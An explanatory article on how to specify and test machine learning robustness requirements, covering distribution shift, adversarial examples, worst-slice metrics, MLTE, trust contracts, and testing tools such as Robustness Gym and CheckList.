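# Building robustness evaluation into machine learning workflows, documentation and checklists

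## What robustness means and why it has been tested apart from development

Robustness is a machine learning system's ability to keep behaving within specified acceptable limits when its inputs or operating conditions change. Such a system learns from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, so it can do well on data that resemble the examples and badly on data that differ in ways nobody thought to check. For example, a photograph may be darker than those in the training set, a customer may misspell a word, or someone may deliberately alter an input to cause an error.

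Developers already use several tools that could include a check for robustness failures. A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model to state its intended use, evaluation results and limitations. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains, how its makers collected it and what it is suited for. A checklist gives the questions a team must answer or the steps it must complete at a set point in its work. All three belong to the development workflow, the stages that lead from a first requirement to a system in use. Researchers have mostly measured robustness outside that workflow, in papers and on benchmarks, which are standard test sets on which anyone can score a model.

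### Robust to what change?

A system is robust only to particular changes in its conditions. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires a robustness claim to specify the system or component, the behaviour it must keep, the conditions that change and the criterion for a good enough result. Its example is an image classifier that must maintain a stated minimum accuracy when Gaussian noise (random speckle) of a stated severity affects the test images. Passing this test gives some information about how the classifier handles speckle, but does not establish how it would handle other changes, such as fog.

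Research has often used the term "robustness" more loosely. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025) found it ill-defined across the field in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of papers published up to July 2022. The general definition they report concerns errors in a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, but both main branches of research they describe concern changes to its inputs.

One branch deals with unintended natural changes, such as sensor noise in poor light, blur, or distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use. For example, Tesla's driving software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. The other branch deals with adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a model fail. For example, stickers deliberately placed on the ground fooled Tesla's Autopilot.

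Attacks have a tidy mathematical form. Write *f* for the model and *x* for a valid input. An adversarial example is a second input *x′* such that

d(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*),

where d measures the distance between the two inputs and ε caps how far the attacker may go. The choice of d matters a good deal. The L0 distance counts how many coordinates (pixels, say) differ, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. Repainting one corner of a picture is a small change under L0 and a large one under L∞. Some methods go further and certify a model, which means proving that no input within a given range changes its classification.

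Natural changes have no such formula, because there is no agreed distance between a clear afternoon and a foggy one. Somebody has to decide which changes the system is likely to face, then collect or construct the data. This may partly explain why Tocchetti and colleagues found little work on defining natural perturbations and a great deal on synthetic attacks and defences. They accept that attack research makes sense against a malicious opponent, but doubt that its results carry over to ordinary operating conditions. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) say more bluntly, in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, that the tiny perturbations of the attack literature rarely occur in practice. This objection is stronger for a factory sensor than for a fraud filter, which people have a motive to defeat.

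### Where a project can lose robustness

Take an invented case, a company that builds a camera system to sort ripe fruit from unripe on a packing line.

At the requirements stage, the team agrees on a target for accuracy, but nobody writes down that the line also runs at night under lamps. At the data stage, the team gathers thousands of photographs, all from one packing house in one summer. Real teams often cannot do better. Tocchetti and colleagues point out that contracts or privacy rules may keep them from seeing data from the place where the system will run. In training, the model learns a shortcut. Most of the ripe fruit sat in blue trays, so the model treats blue as evidence of ripeness and gives right answers for the wrong reason.

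The evaluation stage should catch this, but the team tests on photographs it set aside from the same summer, with the same trays. At deployment, the plant's own software compresses every picture before passing it on, and the developers never tested the model on compressed pictures. Owotogbe and colleagues list failures like this, which arise between components and not in the model alone, among the main difficulties of judging robustness. At the monitoring stage, a new variety of fruit arrives the next year and the plant changes its lamps, but the old test report stays on file as if it still applied.

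None of these failures would have lowered the score in that report. Better test photographs would have exposed some of them, but someone also needed to include the night shift in the requirements and repeat the test with the new fruit.

### Testing a finished model on a benchmark

In separate evaluation, a researcher runs a trained model on a benchmark whose images or sentences contain standard alterations, computes its accuracy and publishes the figure next to those of other models. The advantage is that all models are tested the same way, so a gap between two scores reflects the models rather than the tests. A team that wrote its own tests for its own product would lose this comparability.

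*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls such evaluation learner-centric, because its purpose is to compare learning methods. The paper contrasts it with application-centric evaluation, which aims to predict how a model will behave among the people and software around it. A learner-centric result may never reach a product team. If it does, it may describe a different model from the team's, tested on different data and under changes that the benchmark's makers chose. According to *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), models in industry are also usually larger and more complex than those in research papers, and have to meet domain-specific rules.

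Hutchinson and colleagues studied what research communities report by sampling 200 papers from leading conferences: 100 on language processing (2017 to 2021), 75 on computer vision (2019 to 2021) and 25 on medical imaging (2021). All but five contained a model evaluation. For each paper, they recorded the metrics, the statistical analysis, and whether the test data came from the same distribution as the training data.

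| Papers that reported | Language (97) | Vision, including medical (98) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on test data from the training distribution | 78 | 97 | 175 |
| Results on test data from another distribution | 28 | 25 | 53 |
| Statistical significance | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Error bars or a similar measure of variation | 10 | 16 | 26 |

A paper could count in several rows. Even so, 142 of the 195 papers, or 73%, gave no result on data from a different distribution. In medical imaging, where a model may well be used on images from another hospital's scanner, only 4 of the 25 papers gave such a result. The lack of error bars also matters, because a robustness result is usually a comparison between a score on ordinary data and a score on changed data, and without some measure of variation a reader cannot tell a small drop from chance.

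The count is only a rough measure of robustness testing. "Another distribution" includes cases such as training on texts about earthquakes and testing on texts about floods, and the study does not separately count tests that deliberately perturb inputs. The sample also ends in 2021 and consists of research papers, so it cannot show what companies tested in-house. Hutchinson and colleagues worry that application developers will adopt the research community's habits, along with a set of unstated assumptions.

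Two of the six assumptions they identify bear directly on robustness. The assumption of test data validity is

P(*ŷ* = *y*) ≈ P(*ŷ′* = *y′*),

where the left side is the chance that a prediction *ŷ* matches the true answer *y* in use, and the right side is the same chance on the test sample. Distribution shift breaks the approximation. "Input myopia" is the habit of ignoring the input once the model has made its prediction, so that only right and wrong answers remain to count. An evaluator who works this way cannot report results by slice (a defined subset of the test examples) and so cannot separate a failure to detect a pedestrian on the pavement from a failure to detect one crossing the road. Nor can the evaluator compare the model's answers to two nearly identical inputs, which is what a perturbation test does.

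Adding a robustness benchmark does not fix all of these problems. Hutchinson and colleagues note that some evaluations address distribution shift but keep every other assumption, so a score on shifted data can still count a harmless error and a dangerous one equally. Incentives may also discourage robustness checks, which often need a new set of hard test cases for an existing task. Few papers in the sample contributed only a new dataset for an existing task, and Hutchinson and colleagues suspect that reviewers prefer novelty.

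### The case for starting from the practitioner

The most direct argument for making robustness testing part of development comes from the preprint of the robustness survey, which Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) posted more than two years before its journal publication. They ran 156 queries on four bibliographic databases and collected about 100,000 records. Removing duplicates and papers outside the ten-year window left 35,800, reading abstracts reduced these to 1,800, and further filtering left 560 papers for analysis. They found many algorithms but almost nothing about the people who build systems. They argue that methods that work in theory are not enough if nobody knows what stops developers from using them.

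They proposed that researchers interview practitioners about how they handle robustness and use the interviews to assemble a question bank, a structured collection of the questions developers ask when they try to make a system robust. They also proposed building robustness support into the documentation, checklists and workflows that teams already use, instead of providing it only as new algorithms and metrics.

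The evidence for the gap is that a literature search found no studies of working practice, but the search could have missed some. Its keywords included "human-in-the-loop" and "human knowledge" but not "practitioner", "workflow", "documentation" or "checklist". The filtering also dropped papers whose topic tags appeared only once, which could easily have excluded a lone study of working practice. The gap was also not complete, since *Robustness Gym* (2021) had already reported a trial of its testing toolkit with one team.

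Tocchetti and colleagues interviewed nobody themselves and argued for the value of their proposals by analogy. Interviews about explainability, the effort to make a model's workings understandable, had produced a question bank of that kind. Interviews about fairness had shown that developers lacked guidance on which metric to choose. Tocchetti and colleagues expected a similar gap for robustness, which also has many metrics, and that is a reasonable guess. The closest existing work they named was the interview study by Shankar and colleagues, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), in which 18 engineers described how they keep models running in production. In the 2025 version of their paper, Tocchetti and colleagues still state that nobody has studied the gap between research and practice for robustness, although their literature search ended in July 2022.

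Wang and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for 45 to 70 minutes each about nine qualities of a model, including robustness, and then surveyed 50 others. Data imbalance, where some kinds of case have too few examples, stood out as a major obstacle to both correctness and robustness. Practitioners addressed it with active learning, which picks the most useful new examples for people to label, and kept to traditional rule-based methods when they needed synthetic data. Survey respondents clearly agreed with seven of the study's eight findings. However, covering nine qualities in about an hour left only a few minutes for each. The interviews also defined robustness to include security, because participants saw the two as one thing, so the answers cannot show whether teams treat natural disturbances such as fog differently from deliberate attacks such as fraud.

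Other studies address the subject indirectly. *Zeno* (2023), which presents a tool for examining model behaviour, began with interviews of 18 practitioners about the difficulties of evaluation in general. Participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an industry interview study, felt that organisations needed to focus more on accuracy and robustness, and Owotogbe and colleagues had 128 practitioners rate requirements for robustness audits. These studies are decent evidence that practitioners care about robustness, but none focuses mainly on how a team picks its perturbations, who runs the tests or what happens after a bad result. No robustness question bank seems to have appeared either.

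The proposal to build robustness into existing aids has progressed furthest in documentation. Windmann and colleagues observe that model cards and similar templates list what to document but give little help with how to measure it. They therefore include a measurement procedure with their own card, which is for models that work on industrial sensor data. They tried it on one case, a simulated penicillin fermentation, and report that most of the effort went into organising the data and test scenarios beforehand, after which software could generate the card fairly easily. It is unclear whether another team would find the process as manageable.

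*Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024) gives an overview of robustness within MLOps, the practice of automating how teams build, release and maintain models. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic review, reports that documentation is hard to keep up for organisational and practical reasons. It also finds little guidance on how to combine test results, monitoring, documentation and human review into one record that stays current.

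## Stating a robustness requirement that can be tested

The requirement "the model should be robust" cannot be tested because it doesn't specify a change in conditions or what result would count as a failure. A supplier with good scores on speckled images and a customer unhappy with results on photographs taken under lamps at night could both cite it to support their case.

Philosophical work on the term splits it into parts that a team can fill in. It describes robustness as a relation between a target, meaning whatever should stay stable, and a modifier, meaning whatever changes. The domain is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. Write *T* for the target's original value, *T*ₘ for its value when the modifier takes the setting *m*, d for the distance between two values, *D* for the domain and α for the tolerance. The target is robust if

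d(*T*, *T*ₘ) ≤ α for every *m* in *D*.

For a classifier of X-ray images, the target might be accuracy and the modifier might be the make of X-ray machine. The domain would be the machines in the hospitals that plan to use the classifier, and the tolerance might be three percentage points.

This definition is demanding because it applies to every *m*. If the classifier's performance drops ten points on just one machine, the claim is false, even if hardly any hospital owns that machine. An estimate of uncertainty would instead weight each machine by how likely it is to occur. The domain also needs a boundary. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every model's performance drops on some distribution of data, so nobody can truthfully claim robustness to all changes.

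### The parts of a claim

Owotogbe and colleagues ask for a robustness requirement to state the system, the behaviour, the changing conditions and the criterion. In practice, a team also has to decide how severe the change is, which metric to use and what the requirement leaves out. Suppose a company uses a classifier to mark customer messages as urgent or not urgent, so that staff can read the urgent ones first.

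The team first has to state which components the claim covers. In this company, a spelling corrector edits each message before it reaches the classifier. The classifier alone might do badly on misspelled words while the whole system does well, because the corrector repairs most of them. If the corrector changes an unfamiliar product name into an ordinary word, the system can fail on a message that the classifier alone would get right. A test of the classifier alone is therefore weak evidence about the system, and the claim should give a version number for every component it covers.

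The next part of the requirement is the behaviour, which could be giving the correct label or giving the same label as before. Suppose typing errors turn 10% of the labels from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but 20% of the messages now have a different label. Some systems also have more than one acceptable response. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which sets out contracts for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools), defines acceptable outcomes as a class that can include abstaining or passing the case to someone else. The message team would have to decide whether handing a garbled message to a member of staff counts as a success.

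The requirement should specify both the kind of change and its severity. "Typing errors" could mean one swapped letter in a long message or a mistake in every word. The team could count the errors per hundred characters in a sample of real messages and have its test program insert errors at the same rate. The team must also check that each perturbation (a defined change made to an input) leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, one wrong letter turns "the alarm is not working" into "the alarm is now working", so a change in the classifier's label would not be an error.

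Researchers who generate their own data can state severity exactly. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, drew training points from a standard bell-shaped distribution, then moved or stretched it to produce the test points. One shift moved the distribution three standard deviations along one axis. A company can't describe next year's customers that precisely, so it usually has to define severity through a sample of real cases or a program that simulates them.

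### Measuring the drop and the worst slice

The simplest metric is the accuracy drop:

drop = accuracy on unchanged inputs − accuracy on changed inputs.

If accuracy falls from 92% to 88%, the drop is 4 percentage points. The team should test the model on the same messages with and without the errors, so that the drop comes from the errors and not from a harder set of messages.

A limit on how much performance may drop also needs a requirement for performance on unchanged inputs, because a useless model can have no drop at all. If one message in ten is urgent, a classifier that labels every message "not urgent" scores 90%, and its score stays the same when messages contain typing errors because they never change its answers.

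*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that measuring robustness through task scores such as accuracy lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a measure called Posterior Agreement, derived from a theory of model validation. Accuracy still has an advantage for a requirement that a customer and a developer both have to understand, because each can check it by counting correct answers.

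An overall figure can also hide a group of cases on which the system does badly. Worst-slice accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any slice in a list *S* that the team fixes in advance:

worst-slice accuracy = min over *s* in *S* of accuracy(*s*).

Suppose the fruit-sorting company tests its camera on 900 photographs from the day shift and 100 from the night shift. The model gets 873 of the day photographs right (97%) and 60 of the night ones (60%). Overall accuracy is 93.3%, but worst-slice accuracy is 60%.

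A real system's average robustness score can hide a weakness to one kind of change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, includes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to withstand several kinds of change. On tasks held out from that training, the model's average robustness score was 70.1%, against 28.0% to 47.9% for existing models. It scored 96.3% when an obstacle blocked the robot's path and 91.7% when the robot's starting state changed, but only 20.8% when the camera's calibration shifted. The average would therefore be of little use to a factory where vibration gradually knocks cameras out of line.

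Worst-slice accuracy depends partly on bad luck because it is the lowest of many scores. In a slice of 20 messages, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 5 points, so a team that checks fifty small slices will almost certainly find an alarmingly low score by chance. Setting a minimum slice size and reporting an interval around each score both help.

The measure also covers only the slices that somebody thought to define. Bayram and Ahmed instead divided the input space by the ratio

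*w*(*x*) = *p*_test(*x*) / *p*_train(*x*),

which is large where inputs are common in the test data but were rare in training. They found that models strongly favoured the regions where training data were dense. A method called random forests held up best in their two-dimensional experiments, losing between 0.1% and 2.08%, but in four dimensions most losses exceeded 25%. The data were artificial, so Bayram and Ahmed knew both densities exactly. A product team would have to estimate them, which is hard for anything as complex as text. It can still use the idea roughly, by making a slice of the kinds of message that were scarce in training.

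### The example claim in full

The last part of the requirement is the acceptance criterion, the rule that decides whether a result is good enough. The team has to set it before testing, because almost any result looks tolerable to people who want to release a product. The limit depends on how much harm a failure would do. A tool that supports clinical decisions warrants a tighter limit than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. For the message classifier, the limit should be set by someone who knows the harm a missed urgent message can do.

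The complete claim could read:

> Version 2.0 of the classifier labels English customer messages as urgent or not urgent after the company's spelling corrector has processed them. When the original messages contain typing errors of the kinds and at the rates found in the company's inbox, the classifier's accuracy may be at most 5 percentage points lower than on the same messages without those errors. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for this drop must also be below 5 points. This requirement does not cover other languages, transcribed phone calls or text altered to mislead the classifier.

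The requirement includes an interval because the test uses only a sample of messages. The method used to calculate the interval produces a range that contains the true drop in about 95% of repeated samples. A measured drop of 4 points with an interval from 2.5 to 5.5 would fail because the true drop could plausibly be more than 5 points. With four times as many messages, the interval would be about half as wide, say from 3.25 to 4.75, and the same measured drop would pass. This gives the team a reason to collect enough messages. The limit on the measured drop is redundant once the interval condition holds, but it keeps the requirement readable for people who do not use intervals.

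Without the exclusions, a reader might take "robust to typing errors" to cover a customer who deliberately misspells words to jump the queue. Whoever deploys the classifier can also see from them which tests are still missing. The claim still has a gap because it limits only the average drop. If nine messages in ten are not urgent, the classifier could miss many of the urgent ones and stay within 5 points, so a careful team would set a separate limit for urgent messages.

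### Finding the changes that matter

The example began with typing errors, but a real team has to find out which changes to include. Conventional software often has well-defined corner cases, such as an empty field or a leap day. NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report* records an observation by Michael Hind of IBM Research that, by comparison, corner cases for machine learning are often ill-defined or unknown.

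A few questions from the philosophical literature can start the search. Do the data in use resemble the training data, and do they change over time? Will people adapt their behaviour to get the result they want? For example, customers may learn that the word "emergency" gets a faster reply. Do the model's outputs change what happens next? If staff leave messages marked "not urgent" for days, people may start phoning instead, which would change the mix of messages that still arrive.

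Domain experts can answer much of this from experience. Support staff know that customers type on phones, paste in error codes and mix two languages in a sentence. They can also judge severity. Tocchetti and colleagues describe work by Ning and colleagues in which an expert was asked during training for the most relevant levels of perturbation. They also describe an approach in which people put into words the patterns they saw in a small set of unanticipated failures, and classifiers then learned to recognise those patterns in new data. Experts are less useful for conditions they have never seen, such as the launch of a new product.

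Incident records list changes that have already caused trouble. In Thailand, a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease had matched certified specialists during development, but in clinics it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. A team can turn an entry like that into a test with darker images. For the message classifier, the records would include complaints and the labels that staff corrected by hand. Incident records leave out failures that nobody noticed, such as when a customer got no reply and went to a competitor.

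Teams can start from a shared list of perturbations for their field instead of each writing their own. A list for customer messages might include swapped letters, missing spaces, autocorrect mistakes and abbreviations. One for cameras might include dim light, blur and compression. These lists are likely to include more changes that are easy to program, such as swapped letters, than changes that are hard to program, such as sarcasm. The experts should remove entries that do not occur in their setting and add any that are missing.

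Looking at how a model reaches its answers can suggest further tests. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the example of an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Such a classifier would be expected to make mistakes on pictures of sauce without a spoon and of spoons without sauce. Tocchetti and colleagues recommend comparing the features a model uses with those a person would expect it to use, even when its answers are right. If the message classifier relies heavily on exclamation marks, the team should test it on urgent messages that are written calmly.

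### Negotiating the requirement in MLTE

The people who know which changes matter are often not the people who build the model. In *MLTEing Models*, Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues proposed Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE), a process for getting the two groups to agree. They were responding to problems such as data scientists delivering a model that is accurate enough but too slow to use, because nobody told them about the speed requirement.

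In MLTE, developers and their customers first meet to agree on accuracy goals and metrics. The developers then test and revise the model among themselves as often as needed. At a second meeting, developers, system owners and other stakeholders write a specification listing the properties the model must have to be acceptable in the system around it. MLTE groups these properties under functionality, robustness and costs.

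For each property, the developers choose one or more measurements, which are functions that produce a result. They also write validators, functions that compare a result with an acceptable value or range. The software stores the results and combines them with the specification in a report that everyone can read. In the message example, the property would be robustness to typing errors, the measurement would calculate the drop and its interval, and the validator would check that the interval's upper end is below 5.

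The sample code's specification, however, lists two properties, task efficacy and the computing resources used in training, without numbers. The threshold, an accuracy above 0.85, appears only in the later code that loads the saved results and builds the report. Maffey and colleagues also have the model developers define the acceptable ranges. A developer could therefore pick the threshold after seeing the score, which defeats the purpose of an acceptance criterion. A team that adopts the process can avoid this by agreeing on the threshold at the second meeting and storing it with the specification.

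Maffey and colleagues wrote that MLTE was at an early stage of use and that practitioners had yet to evaluate it. They planned interviews about how organisations test their systems and how MLTE would fit in. Their paper explains a sensible procedure but gives no evidence that teams using it write better requirements or find more failures.

### Trust contracts and the difficulty of writing them down

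Shen puts a similar agreement into mathematical form. A trust contract states what someone is trusting a model to do, and consists of

*C* = (*P*, {*T*ᵢ}, *S*),

where *P* is the distribution of data the contract covers, each *T*ᵢ is a task that measures some property of the model's behaviour, and *S* is a function that returns 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the message example, *P* would be customer messages with typing errors, the tasks would measure accuracy with and without the errors, and *S* would apply the 5-point rule.

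A person's trust in the model is then the probability P(*S* = 1 | *B*), where *B* is the body of evidence. How they estimate it depends on whether the contract is accessible, meaning that its tasks are clear and plenty of data from *P* are available. If so, the team can measure performance directly. If not, it has to reason from substitute data, which can lead to mistakes. Shen describes developers who trained early medical models on one hospital's data and wrongly expected them to work at another, although the evidence supported a conclusion about the first hospital only.

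Shen thinks developers often treat these contracts as an afterthought, and argues that they should write the contract first and build the model to meet it, rather than search for a use that suits an existing model. One model may need several contracts, since each group of users cares most about the data closest to its own situation.

Tocchetti and colleagues describe trust contracts as possibly the closest existing proposal to practical support for robustness, but object that there is no appropriate way to formalise them. They give no argument for this, and Shen's definition is already formal. The objection makes better sense if it is about specifying *P*, because nobody can write down the distribution of all the messages that customers will send next year. Shen concedes that contracts can be underspecified and that ethical principles are hard to turn into computable functions, but sees this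 as a reason to work harder on the definitions.

How hard it is to state the requirement depends on the change. For typing errors, a fixed set of messages and a program that inserts the errors together define a distribution that anyone can sample from. The requirement is then exact, even if the program imitates real typing badly. For "whatever customers write after the next product launch", no such program exists. There may also be more general limits, and *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) examines those that face any reasonable precise notion of robustness.

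Later work has produced several formats for contracts. *ScenicProver* (2025) uses pairs (*A*, *G*), where *A* is an assumption about the conditions and *G* is what the component guarantees when *A* holds. Both are formulas in a logic that can describe events over time, and the software works out the probability that a run satisfies "if *A*, then *G*". A run in which *A* is false satisfies the contract automatically, so a high probability can be misleading. If fog occurs in 1% of runs, a car that fails every time in fog still satisfies its fog contract 99% of the time. Calculating the probability of *G* among only the foggy runs would reveal the problem.

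*CUBICS* (2026) comes closer to that by giving a safety-relevant component a separate contract for each operating situation and then combining the contracts into an overall guarantee. A weak result in one situation therefore stays visible next to the overall figure. The paper evaluates only individual components and leaves contracts across several connected components to future work.

Some contracts are simple enough for software to check. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (2026) attaches contracts to the functions programmers call to train and test models. One type of contract checks whether the training and test data have similar enough distributions. This can catch a careless split of the data, but it does not compare either part with the data the model will receive in use. It might also flag a robustness test, because such a test changes the test data on purpose.

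*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates hard constraints from soft ones for AI agents, whose behaviour can vary between runs. An agent may break a soft constraint if it recovers within a set window. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* allows a team to keep limits that change often in a separately versioned document, so it can tighten a limit without rewriting the description of the behaviour.

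*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for physical systems that contain learned components, recommends contracts that list assumptions such as sensor quality, weather and distribution shift. It accepts probabilistic statements in place of strict yes-or-no properties, but warns that these specifications are not guarantees in themselves. It also recommends revising the contract when the model, the training data or the conditions of use change. On that advice, the message company would need to review its claim if it started accepting messages in Spanish, even if the classifier stayed the same.

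## Choosing and building robustness tests

Once the message company has agreed on its claim about typing errors, someone has to build the test. The team will probably also want tests for slang, very long messages or messages in two languages, but it won't have time to build them all.

*Robustness Gym*, a toolkit for testing language-processing models, is the most complete early attempt to help practitioners with this work. Its developers, from Stanford, Salesforce Research and the University of North Carolina, set out to solve three problems. First, practitioners have a huge number of possible tests to choose from and little research on which to run next. Second, most tools support only some kinds of test, so a team that wants a broad evaluation has to combine several. Third, the results are then scattered across those tools, which makes them hard to store, compare and report. Few of the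 published models that the developers checked came with any results.

### Four kinds of test

*Robustness Gym* supports four kinds of test, which it illustrates with a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A subpopulation is a group of existing examples with something in common, such as reviews of fewer than 50 words. A transformation alters existing examples, for instance by replacing words with synonyms, to check that the model still responds correctly. An attack alters examples to exploit a weakness in the model. For example, an attacker might find that adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review makes the model misclassify it. An evaluation set is a separate collection of examples that the team can download or write, such as new reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist.

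The kind of test affects what a team can conclude. The developers also tested commercial services that match names in a text to Wikipedia pages. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the first "Lincoln" should be matched to the page for the car maker and the second to the page for the city in Nebraska. Google's service scored 54.1% on sentences in which every name was capitalized and 38.2% on sentences in which none was. Microsoft's service scored 66.0% and 35.7% on the same two groups.

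This looks like sensitivity to capitals, but the sentences without them may also differ in other ways, such as mentioning more obscure things. A transformation that removed the capitals from the same sentences would separate the two explanations. The advantage of subpopulations is that they are real text, whereas a transformation can produce sentences nobody would write.

### Deciding what to run next

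The toolkit's developers propose a loop that a team repeats for as long as it uses the model. The team decides what to test next, builds slices for that test, adds them to a shared test set, and generates a report.

Which tests to run depends on the task, the goal, the team's resources and what it has already tested. A company worried about spammers should run attacks, while one about to enter a new market needs data from outside its current one. Testing on subpopulations suits a team with little computing power because it reuses predictions the model has already made, whereas attacks can need a lot of computation. The developers also suggest starting with broad slices, such as long and short inputs, and moving to narrow ones, such as questions about the Beatles, as the model's weak areas become clearer. The advice is sensible, but they offer it as a starting point for research and did not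 check whether teams that follow it find more failures.

To build slices, the software first works out and stores facts about each example, such as which people and places it mentions, then uses them to select or alter examples. It puts the slices in a "testbench", a test set with a version number. It also records where the data came from and which steps produced each slice, so a colleague can rebuild it, and generates a report with the model's score on every slice.

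### Three hours with a Salesforce team

The developers tried the toolkit in a three-hour video session with one member of the team behind Salesforce's commercial sentiment model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. The team had relied mainly on a private validation set. Its main concern was bias towards identity groups, so the session started with texts containing any of nine identity-related words. The model did no worse on these texts than it did on average.

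Testing on texts about particular topics then revealed performance drops of up to 18%. Simulated typing errors and paraphrases lowered performance by 6%, and it was 5% lower on a sentiment dataset from the internet. The session covered 172 subpopulations, four transformations and the outside dataset. Performance fell significantly on 12 of the subpopulations and under all four transformations.

Afterwards, the team member gave the toolkit 5 out of 5 for ease of use and said they were very likely to adopt it. However, they had only watched one of the developers run it over a shared screen. They were also keen before the session, when they gave 5 out of 5 to the statement that they would benefit from such a library. The account of the session doesn't include slice sizes, and with 172 subpopulations a few low scores could easily be due to chance.

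The trial shows that someone who knows the toolkit can find plausible weak spots in a commercial model within an afternoon, but not that a team would find them without expert help, or that this team later fixed its model or used the toolkit again.

### Testing behaviour with CheckList

CheckList, a slightly older method, is better supported by evidence from users. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it and, despite the name, it is a method for writing tests rather than a list of steps to tick off. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities the model should have, such as handling negation, the order of events or typing errors, and whose columns are three types of test.

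A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, like a unit test in ordinary software. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the model's answer. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way, or at least not move it the opposite way. The table gives one test of each type, with the rate at which three commercial sentiment services failed it in late 2019.

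| Test type | Example | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor" should be positive or neutral | 54.2% | 29.4% | 18.8% |
| Invariance | Changing San Jose to Denver should not affect the answer | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Directional | Adding "You are lame" should not make the score more positive | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, because they compare the model's answers with each other. The message company could run them on thousands of unlabelled messages. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes an invariance test, so the company would still need some tests with known answers.

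Minimum functionality tests can also expose failures that testing on a subpopulation of real data misses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT, a language model they had trained further on film reviews. It was right on 91.5% of the real reviews that contained a negation, but failed on 84.8% of simple sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The change of subject from films to air travel probably didn't cause these failures, since BERT made no mistakes on short airline sentences with plainly positive or negative adjectives. Other words in the real reviews may often have indicated the right answer.

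CheckList's software helps testers write many such sentences from a template. A template might have gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a noun, which the software fills with every combination of words from three lists, so 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 nouns would produce 1,000 sentences. A language model can suggest more words, which the tester then sorts.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a user study with 18 participants, 8 from industry and 10 from academia. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. One group of six had no help, another had short descriptions of the capabilities, and a third had both the descriptions and the template software. Because time was short, all participants wrote only minimum functionality tests.

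| Average per participant | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the written list of capabilities, which takes almost no effort to provide. Templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40, but the group that had them found only 0.7 more bugs per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance with six people in each group. These results suggest that CheckList's list of capabilities helps quite a lot, although *Robustness Gym* criticizes CheckList for giving little guidance on what to test next.

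The study provides less evidence about robustness in particular. Participants with no help had already thought of testing it, and the list mainly led people to test other capabilities, such as negation. The study also left out invariance and directional tests, the types closest to perturbation tests. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, although another person's ratings gave nearly identical totals.

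A five-hour session at Microsoft did include all three types. The team behind the company's sentiment service thought up about 30 tests, and Ribeiro and colleagues helped implement about 20 of them. The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would definitely add CheckList to its development cycle. As in the Salesforce session, the method's inventors did some of the work.

### Small changes to tables of numbers

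A credit model that works on a table of numbers has no words to misspell, so the tester has to decide how far each number may move. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, describe a method from the model risk team at the bank Wells Fargo. For each row of data, they make *K* slightly altered copies and compare the model's predictions on the copies with its prediction on the original. The change to a numeric column *j* is

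Δ*x*ⱼ = *ε*ⱼ × *b* × *σ*ⱼ,

where *σ*ⱼ is the column's standard deviation, *ε*ⱼ is random noise from a bell-shaped distribution and *b* is the "budget" that sets the size of the changes. In a column with a standard deviation of 1, a budget of 2% keeps nearly every altered value within 0.06 of the original.

The instability of the prediction for one row is

√[ (1/*K*) Σₖ (*ŷ*ₖ − *ŷ*)² ],

where *ŷ* is the prediction on the original row and *ŷ*ₖ is the prediction on copy *k*. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 20% chance of default, and gives four altered copies 21%, 19%, 24% and 20%. The instability is about 2.1 percentage points. Averaging over all the rows gives a figure for the model.

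This figure has no upper limit, so Prakash R and colleagues recommend it mainly for comparing models. A team using it in an acceptance criterion would have to decide how much movement is harmful. Like the accuracy drop, the figure can be zero for a useless model, such as one that gives every applicant the same chance of default. A high value may also come from a real threshold in the data.

Much of the method is meant to keep the altered rows realistic. The noise follows the correlations in the original data, so if unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises, the altered rows show the same pattern. The software also rounds values in whole-number columns and changes any value outside the original range to the nearest limit of that range.

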